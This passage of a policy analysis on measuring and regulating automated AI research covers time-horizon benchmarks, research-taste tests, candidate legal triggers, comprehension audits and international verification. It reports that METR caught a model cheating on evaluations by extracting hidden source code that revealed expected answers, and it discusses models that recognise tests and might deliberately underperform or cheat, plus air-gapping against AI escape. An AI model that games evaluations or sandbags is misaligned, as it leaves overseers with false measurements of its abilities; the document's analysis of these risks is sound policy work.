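The range for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from a June evaluation in which METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model could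 not fully automate AI research.

The human times are another source of error. METR calculates that one in five of its individual timings is wrong by more than a factor of about three. The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. When METR recalculated the 50 per cent horizon as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, it fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because a steeper curve fitted the data best without the occasional failures on easy tasks.

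The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single value. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. This complicates a legal threshold, because a regulator would have to rely on a single model's value to decide whether that model had crossed it.

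### Designing experiments and choosing questions

A good programmer with poor judgement can do well on most of these tests. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates judgement from programming skill. The model under test describes experiments in words, and a second model, always Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Each of the eight tasks has a limit of 40 hours of computing on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline.

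They measured how much experimental compute each participant needed to reach a given score. If an expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 per cent range from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

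The models' final results have improved much more slowly. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the best score each participant reached, regardless of compute, model performance doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have mainly become quicker at getting a good result.

TasteVal scores the design and interpretation of experiments together, but the transcripts suggest that models are weaker at interpretation than at design. The strongest human participants first measured how much the score varied between runs, and later dismissed any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Without this check, a researcher can't tell whether a two-point gain is real, and may spend months building on a result that was due to chance.

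Jaffe and Sherburn also used Fable 5.0 to check 540 of the models' submissions for original ideas, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, and most of them combined known methods. Originality therefore does not distinguish AI from people on these tasks, and 40 hours on one chip may be too little for either to invent something new.

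Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into Cunningham and colleagues' model of self-sustaining acceleration. If AI directed every experiment and no money went to human researchers, the efficiency gains would sustain an acceleration under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, this would hold under far fewer of them. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, since laboratories run much larger experiments than theirs, and many at once.

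TasteVal gives models the research problem, so it does not test how well they choose questions. TASTE, which Anthropic released in August 2026, comes closer to testing this. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to rate them. Models then picked the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would agree with the researchers' choice 77 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would give 50 per cent. The best model, Fable 5, scored 60 per cent. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between about 40 and 60 per cent, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

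TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who could be wrong about which proposals would succeed. TasteVal's score depends instead on whether the experiments worked. Other evidence also suggests that models are poor at deciding what is worth doing. METR had models design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *rTaste* (2026), another test, agents start from a published paper and choose what to investigate, which is closer to the first stage of research.

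TasteVal and TASTE suggest that AI can beat experts at designing experiments once someone has set the question and the measure of success. It is less reliable at interpreting the results and has yet to show that it can choose the questions.

The newest models also fail at some well-defined work. Chan and colleagues report failures by GPT-6 on OpenAI's research debugging tasks. GPT-6 could have a time horizon of a working week and still fail in this way. If GPT-6 Astra's curve had the same slope as in the Opus 4.6 example, the model would fail about one four-hour task in five. In a laboratory, a person would have to step in each time, so even occasional failures of this kind can keep research from being fully automated.

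### Why scores do not show the distance to full automation

Tests are better at ruling out full automation than at confirming it. If a model repeatedly fails at something research requires, people are still necessary, but passing a test shows only that the model can do the tasks in it. None of the tests described here covers deciding what to train at full scale or whether to approve a finished model. Once a model passes nearly everything in a test, as happened with some of the tests behind Anthropic's risk reports, that test can no longer rule out full automation either.

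Most test tasks also come with a clear measure of success, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scoring function from four of their tasks, so models had to work out whether they were making progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the effect, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had seen their scores. METR's original tasks are tidier than Jaffe and Sherburn's, averaging about 3.7 on a 16-factor scale of messiness, compared with the 7.5 that Jaffe and Sherburn give their own.

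An automatic check can also pass work that a person would reject. Chan and colleagues cite *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (Whitfill, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that much of the AI-written code that passes SWE-bench's automatic tests would not be good enough for the projects it was written for. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it relied on automatic checks.

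Scores depend on the software around the model too. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20 per cent with OpenAI's agent software and 7.7 per cent with an open-source alternative. A developer that wanted to stay below a legal threshold could test its model with poor software or limit the computing time for its reasoning. A regulator would need to run the tests itself, or at least specify the conditions.

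Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness limits what its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra can show. A model that recognised a test of research ability could hold back and get a falsely reassuring low score, or cheat and score higher than its ability warrants. Careful test design helps with cheating. Jaffe and Sherburn checked the final submissions of the newest models and found none.

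### Whether AI will automate months-long projects by mid-2028

Chan and colleagues write that "tentative extrapolations" of recent trends suggest AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. They rely on METR's time horizon, which they say has doubled about every three months since 2024, and doubled about every seven months before then.

The table repeats the calculation with more recent figures. It starts from a 40-hour horizon for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and counts three months of work as 500 hours.

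| Doubling time | Three-month project | Six-month project |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | October 2027 | February 2028 |
| 7 months | October 2028 | May 2029 |

At the current pace, mid-2028 is a little cautious. A twofold error in the starting point would move the date by only one doubling time, so a change in the pace matters more. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' compute and they could no longer expand it so quickly. METR's November results show no such slowdown yet. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours, which also proved too low.

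The projection assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship was more regular above 30 minutes, but the tasks Fithian analysed are far shorter than a project lasting months.

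The word "automate" is a bigger problem, because the projection uses the 50 per cent horizon, and a company would hesitate to hand over a three-month project with an even chance of failing. If the 80 per cent horizon stays at a tenth of the 50 per cent one, as in the Opus 4.6 example, it will reach any given length about a year later. METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas a months-long research project usually involves other people and a goal that changes as results come in. The trend therefore supports a forecast that AI will complete many long, well-specified projects by mid-2028, but not that AI research will be fully automated by then. Chan and colleagues say only that the possibility of full automation within a few years deserves to be taken seriously.

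Testing the projection directly would be expensive. Jaffe and Sherburn allowed $119 an hour for their experts' salaries. At that rate, one person's attempt at a three-month task would cost about $60,000, and thirty tasks with two attempts each would cost $3.6 million. The models' horizon would also have nearly doubled by the time the results came in. METR could instead estimate how long the tasks would take people, but by its own calculation, one in five of its existing estimates is off by more than a factor of four.

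## Wordings that could be enforced

A law on automated AI research could refer to what a company's AI can do, how the company uses it, how fast the company's models improve or how much compute the company uses. Each wording covers different companies, and a regulator can check compliance with some wordings much more easily than with others. Three invented companies help to compare the wordings.

At Company A, AI does 95 per cent of the research and staff approve every decision within seconds. The company is short of chips for experiments, so its models improve only 1.5 times as fast as before. At Company B, AI does 60 per cent of the research while people choose the questions and interpret the results, but its models improve three times as fast as before. At Company C, AI does all the research by itself, but only on small models that are too weak to harm anyone. A and B train their largest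 models with more than 10^26 operations, and C uses about a millionth as many.

A regulator should worry about A, whose staff may no longer understand their own research, and about B, which may be progressing faster than it can do safety testing. The regulator could leave C alone, at least for now.

### Four wordings and three companies

Suppose a law applies to a developer under one of these conditions:

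- **Capability:** it has AI that is able to do all AI research at least as well and as cheaply as people.
- **Activity:** it lets AI conduct research without human direction.
- **Rate of progress:** its leading models improve more than twice as fast as they did in a fixed earlier period.
- **Compute:** it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, which legislators use as a stand-in for the ability to automate research.

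The table gives the result for each company and what the company would do to stay outside the law.

| Trigger | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Probably covered; would reserve a few tasks for staff and never test AI on them | Not covered; would avoid testing AI on the other 40 per cent | Covered; would argue that its AI cannot do research on large models |
| Activity | Not covered; would keep its approvers | Not covered; would keep its researchers | Covered; would hire one person to choose questions |
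| Rate of progress | Not covered; would hold models back if it obtained more chips | Covered; would hold models back or pick a benchmark that shows slower progress | Not covered; would stay away from leading models |
| Compute | Covered; would train smaller models or squeeze more out of old ones | Covered; would do the same as A | Not covered; would stay small |

Under the capability wording, Company A has fully automated its research if its AI could also do the last 5 per cent of the work. A has a strong incentive not to find out, so the regulator would have to run its own tests, and Kinniment and colleagues warned in November 2026 that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Dropping the word "all" would make the trigger easier to prove, but it would then cover almost every company with a good coding agent. The precursor ban in the Sanders-Casar bill has the same problem.

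Setting a percentage would not help much unless the law also said what counts as AI doing the work. Bodkin and colleagues report that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, and that AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of it. A law that applied at 50 per cent would cover Anthropic only if it counted work that AI collaborated on as well as work that AI led.

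The activity wording gives the worst result, because it covers only the harmless company. Real companies already describe their work in terms that would exempt them. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running the experiments that people direct. People may also direct very little of the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. At its last step, Claude starts most of the agents itself, while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny put Anthropic one step below this and "pushing toward" it. A company's lawyers could plausibly call steering by intent human direction, so the law would have to define "human direction".

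A threshold based on the rate of progress avoids arguments about who did the work. It covers Company B even if the tripling came from hiring or buying chips. That is a false alarm if the law is aimed at automation, but not if the law is meant to give society time to adapt. Its main fault is delay. METR's finding that Anthropic might already have crossed its own threshold came 16 weeks after the date it applied to. In that time, Company B would make as much progress as it used to make in 48 weeks.

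Only the compute limit classifies all three companies correctly, and it does so by coincidence, because it would equally cover a company that trained large models without using any AI in its research. It also gives A no reason to bring its researchers back, since A would still be covered. But a developer knows before training whether it will exceed the limit, and an inspector can check the amount of compute against the company's chips and electricity use.

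A law could therefore use compute to decide which companies it covers, and other tests to decide what they must do. The compute test would exclude Company C. A test based on the rate of progress would identify Company B, and a stricter test of human direction would identify Company A.

Leaving C out carries some risk, because a method that works on small models may also work on large ones. Small versions of C already exist. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released AutoResearch, an open-source program in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for five minutes and keeps the change if the model improves. Bodkin and colleagues still consider frontier companies a much larger threat, because dangerous self-improvement requires frontier models, large datasets and a lot of compute. A statute could exempt C but cover any frontier developer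 that trained a large model with C's methods.

### Tiers and early warning

With only one threshold, a regulator must either restrict companies on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence, which may come too late. Tiers make this choice easier because duties can increase as the evidence gets stronger.

How much evidence a duty needs depends on what mistakes would cost. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed alarm and p the chance that a company has really crossed the line. Acting is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which gives:

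act when p > F / (F + M)

Suppose an extra report costs a company $1 million, and missing an early sign of danger would cost society $49 million. The regulator should then demand the report once the chance of danger passes 2 per cent. If halting a training run costs $1 billion and missing the danger would cost $4 billion, the chance has to pass 20 per cent. Nobody can reliably estimate what losing control of AI would cost, but the formula shows why cheap duties should begin early.

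A regulator could also use the margin of error in a measurement. For example, a company might have to report in more detail once the top of the estimated range passed a doubling of progress, and slow down only once the bottom did. METR's main estimate for Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times, so under this rule Anthropic would have had to report in more detail but not slow down.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (April 2025) proposes two thresholds. AI reaches the first when it significantly automates or accelerates AI development, and the second when it could rapidly improve by itself until it had catastrophic capabilities. The paper lists indicators for each but has no metric for the second. It offers the thresholds as aids to communication, not as triggers, so a statute that borrowed them would have to add numbers, name an assessor and set a timetable. The first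 threshold would be easier to turn into law, since Anthropic's 26 per cent and METR's estimate of a near doubling are evidence that a company has reached it.

The Chinese column *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI begins to build itself", Huxiu, 2026) proposes five levels, each with specific duties. It argues that the safety plans of OpenAI and Anthropic concentrate on models' abilities and catastrophic risks, and pay too little attention to the separate parts of the self-improvement loop.

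| Level | What AI does | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with ordinary research | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolate the system and keep logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Limit its resources and permissions; submit to outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research process | Obtain a special licence; submit to continuous audit |
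| 5 | Improves itself recursively in the full sense | Never develop it unsupervised; give every experiment the highest security and a joint international evaluation |

Outside bodies would have real access to the models, and developers would keep logs that nobody could alter. Checks would become more frequent at higher levels, from one-off tests to continuous audits. The proposal provides the most protection against missed alarms at the highest level, where it forbids unsupervised work in principle, even if nobody has shown it to be dangerous.

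Company B would be at level 4. Company A would be at level 4 or 5, depending on whether its approvals count as supervision. Company C could also reach level 5 if each of its small models built the next one, so the scheme needs a minimum model size.

Huxiu also describes four "gates". The deployment gate requires a person to approve every major change, which Company A already does in seconds. The evaluation gate is harder to satisfy in name only. It divides the work so that no single AI system can propose a change, test it and accept the result. An inspector could check this from the company's software permissions, without judging how attentive its staff were. The gate would be weaker if the separate systems were copies of the same model and missed the same problems.

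### Separating RSI from routine development

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit, is trying to find thresholds that a government could act on. Its project with the Future of Life Institute began with an $875,000 grant, according to *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). IST expects RSI to develop gradually, through improvements in models, their tools and the software that coordinates them. At the project's launch in August, IST found no agreement on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause.

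In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first article in the project's series, published in December 2026, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations need stronger safeguards. The second question is sensible because a model's danger depends partly on how it is deployed. One company might use a model to answer programming questions, while another lets the same model start training runs and replace itself with the result.

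In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, RSI means that an AI system can improve its architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. Development is routine if the gains are trivial or if the improved model is never used in the research. On this definition, Company C is doing routine development if one large, unchanging model runs all its experiments, but RSI if its small models take over the work, even though those models are harmless. A and B are both doing RSI as long as their new models help to build the next ones.

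The British government's AI Security Institute uses a stricter definition. Its *Technical primer*, published on November 30, says people often use "recursive self-improvement" to mean full automation, with no need for human intervention. That definition would exclude B and probably A. A company operating in both countries could have RSI under one definition but not the other.

To enforce IST's definition, a regulator would have to know when a company gives a new model a role in research and how much better the company's next models become as a result. The natural time to check is whenever a new model takes on such a role, because a calendar deadline could fall months later. The developer would supply the records, and an outside evaluator would need access to the old and new models to compare them. How often the regulator raised false alarms or missed real ones would depend mostly on the word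 "meaningfully". If it covered a 1 per cent saving in training time, which AlphaEvolve achieved for Gemini, the regulator would have to investigate routine engineering every week. If it covered only a doubling, the regulator would miss a series of smaller gains that added up to one.

### Comprehension audits

None of these lines shows whether staff at Company A understand the work they approve. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits that would test this by having staff explain their work without help from AI.

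The auditors would preferably come from outside the company and work inside it for months. They would need to be as qualified as the company's researchers, and the company would have to train them much as it trains new technical staff. They could read source code and internal documents, follow how the company allocates its research compute, and receive alerts before large training runs and releases. They would choose what to audit partly at random and partly by looking for signs of inattention, such as a fall in comments from human reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues found that by June 2026, reviewers in open-source AI projects wrote 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had written on code in general in early 2024.

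The meeting might last ninety minutes, and the company would get too little notice to cram for it. For every important part of the work, at least one person would have to be reasonably familiar with the results and able to explain the design, how the software behaves and why the team made its choices. They would not have to explain why the model itself behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can. The auditors would judge what staff understood when they approved the work, so learning it afterwards would not count.

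How many audits a company needs depends on how common the problem is. If staff do not understand a share *p* of the work, and auditors pick *n* pieces at random, then:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of work that staff do not understand | Chance that 17 audits find a case | Audits needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | 90 |
| 10% | 83% | 44 |
| 25% | 99% | 17 |

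Bodkin and colleagues regard 17 audits a quarter as a modest number. That many would quickly expose Company A, whose staff approve work in seconds and could hardly understand most of it. But the audits could easily miss the problem at a company where humans no longer understood one project in twenty, even if that project was the most dangerous one, so the auditors also need to follow up warning signs.

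False alarms would be fairly common too. If auditors wrongly failed 2 per cent of the work that staff did understand, a blameless company would have a 29 per cent chance of at least one failure in 17 audits. To soften this, the proposal allows a conditional pass for gaps in less important areas and appeals to a review board. But a failed audit would stop the release of any system that depended on the work, even for internal testing, and the restriction would stay in force during an appeal. Bodkin and colleagues evidently consider missing a real problem worse than an unnecessary delay. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases.

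No frontier company has tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature. Few people are qualified to conduct them and do not depend on the companies for access or income. The audits would do little about Company B, whose researchers might explain everything perfectly while progress tripled. They are a good answer to empty approval, the hardest problem for the activity wording, but they cannot replace a limit on speed.

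### Reporting, auditing and pacing

Chan and colleagues would begin by collecting information, because they accept that nobody has yet worked out how to define the onset of an intelligence explosion precisely. They suggest that governments consider making companies report three kinds of information to officials and outside auditors:

- how likely an explosion is, including how the company divides its research budget among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers;
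- whether one has begun, including the share of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of improvements in algorithms;
- how well people oversee the work, including how the company decides to widen a model's internal use, what part AI plays in high-stakes decisions, and any incidents.

The strictest duties would fall on companies whose AI is at the frontier of research ability or above some meaningful threshold. This is a capability test, but a mistake in applying it would usually lead only to extra paperwork. Company C, for example, might have to file reports without having to stop its research.

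For companies that warrant closer attention, Chan and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators test AI systems before internal deployment, or that auditors or supervisors work permanently inside the company. They compare this with the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants, and with federal bank supervision. An on-site inspector could learn of a new model within days, whereas a published review takes months.

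They do not set how often companies should report, but Anthropic's figures suggest that quarterly reports would be too infrequent. Between March and August 2026, the share of research that Claude led grew about sevenfold every three months. At that pace, a company that reported 10 per cent in one quarter would reach about 70 per cent by the next. Monthly reports would be much safer, and a large jump should trigger an immediate one.

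Chan and colleagues' pacing measures would come after this. Governments could make continued development conditional on good monitoring of automated research or on consulting more of the people it affects. They could also limit how much a company's models improve within a set period. If the limit were twice the old pace, Company B would have to spread four months of its current progress over six. The company might use the extra two months for safety testing, or might keep improving a model in secret and release it on schedule. The limit would therefore have to cover internal models.

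Other measures would apply to the equipment. They could restrict some evaluations and uses of automated research systems to networks with no outside connection. Data centre operators could also prepare ways to pause particular research jobs without shutting down everything else. If the alarm proves false, pausing one job for hours does much less harm than halting all development, so officials could order such a pause on weaker evidence.

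Chan and colleagues worry more than the other proposers that a government could misuse such powers, for instance by slowing research at every company except one it favoured. Publishing the criteria in advance and giving companies a quick appeal would make favouritism harder. Chan and colleagues ask legislators to weigh the danger of misuse, and the harm from delaying useful progress, against the danger of an unchecked explosion, but they don't say how much weight each should get. They also want governments to prepare emergency measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives, because an explosion could be over before a legislature had finished debating.

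### Gaming the indicators

If a law restricts a company based on a number, the company has a reason to influence that number, and the choice of baseline offers one of the easiest ways to do so. Suppose a law applies when progress is twice as fast as in the previous year. A company whose progress becomes 1.9 times as fast each year never meets the condition, even though after three years its progress is almost seven times as fast as at the start. A fixed baseline prevents this, but the benchmarks behind it will stop measuring progress well as models approach perfect scores, and whoever chooses the new ones will have some control over the result.

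A company can also benefit from uncertainty by withholding data. Under the rule that imposes limits only when the bottom of the range passes a doubling, this would widen the range and postpone the limits. The law could discourage withholding by assuming the worst about anything the company fails to supply, which METR had no power to do at Anthropic.

Companies could manipulate indicators of human involvement in another way, by telling staff to leave more comments on code or spend longer on each approval. AI could write the comments. Bodkin and colleagues accept that stable figures would not prove that staff understood the work. They suggest comparing the figures with audit results, which would show whether a measure had stopped being informative. A regulator could also keep some indicators secret or vary them, although companies have a fair claim to know in advance what the law requires.

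A regulator could also compare what a company tells it with what the company tells investors, and ask for an explanation if the two differ. A company has a motive to emphasise how much of its research AI does when it wants to raise money, and to play this down when it wants to avoid regulation. Securities law already punishes companies that mislead investors.

### Verification between countries

An agreement between rival countries needs a trigger that each can verify in the other. The compute limit is the most practical, because large data centres are hard to hide and inspectors can count chips. Outsiders can partly measure a rate of progress, since anyone can test a public model. But METR's estimate for Anthropic rose when METR included internal models, and a government that wanted to hide its progress would keep more of its models internal.

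To check whether people direct the research, inspectors would need access to logs, software and staff, and they would learn how to do the research in the process. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment for a similar reason, and a government would be even less willing to show such details to a rival's inspectors. The problem is worse for comprehension audits, because these require staff to explain their methods clearly to an outsider.

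Each country could instead audit its own companies and share the results. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with incident reports and agreed norms for sharing early-warning indicators. These would build some trust, but a government could send false figures, so they would work best alongside physical checks on compute. Inspectors who knew a data centre's chip count could at least calculate the maximum amount of research it could be doing. Chan and colleagues also want more research into verification methods before anyone has to rely on them.

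Mistakes are more dangerous between countries than between a regulator and a company. If one country misses the signs that another has crossed the line, it may fall permanently behind. If it wrongly believes that the other has crossed, it might attack first. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could tempt rivals into pre-emptive action. They therefore want countries to state in advance whether and how they would deter others from expanding automated research, and to rehearse a crisis in war games.

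Some safety measures would make verification harder. Networks with no outside connection make it harder for AI systems to escape and for thieves to steal model weights, but they would also prevent foreign inspectors from monitoring remotely. Inspectors would have to work on site, in the buildings where a country keeps its most valuable research.
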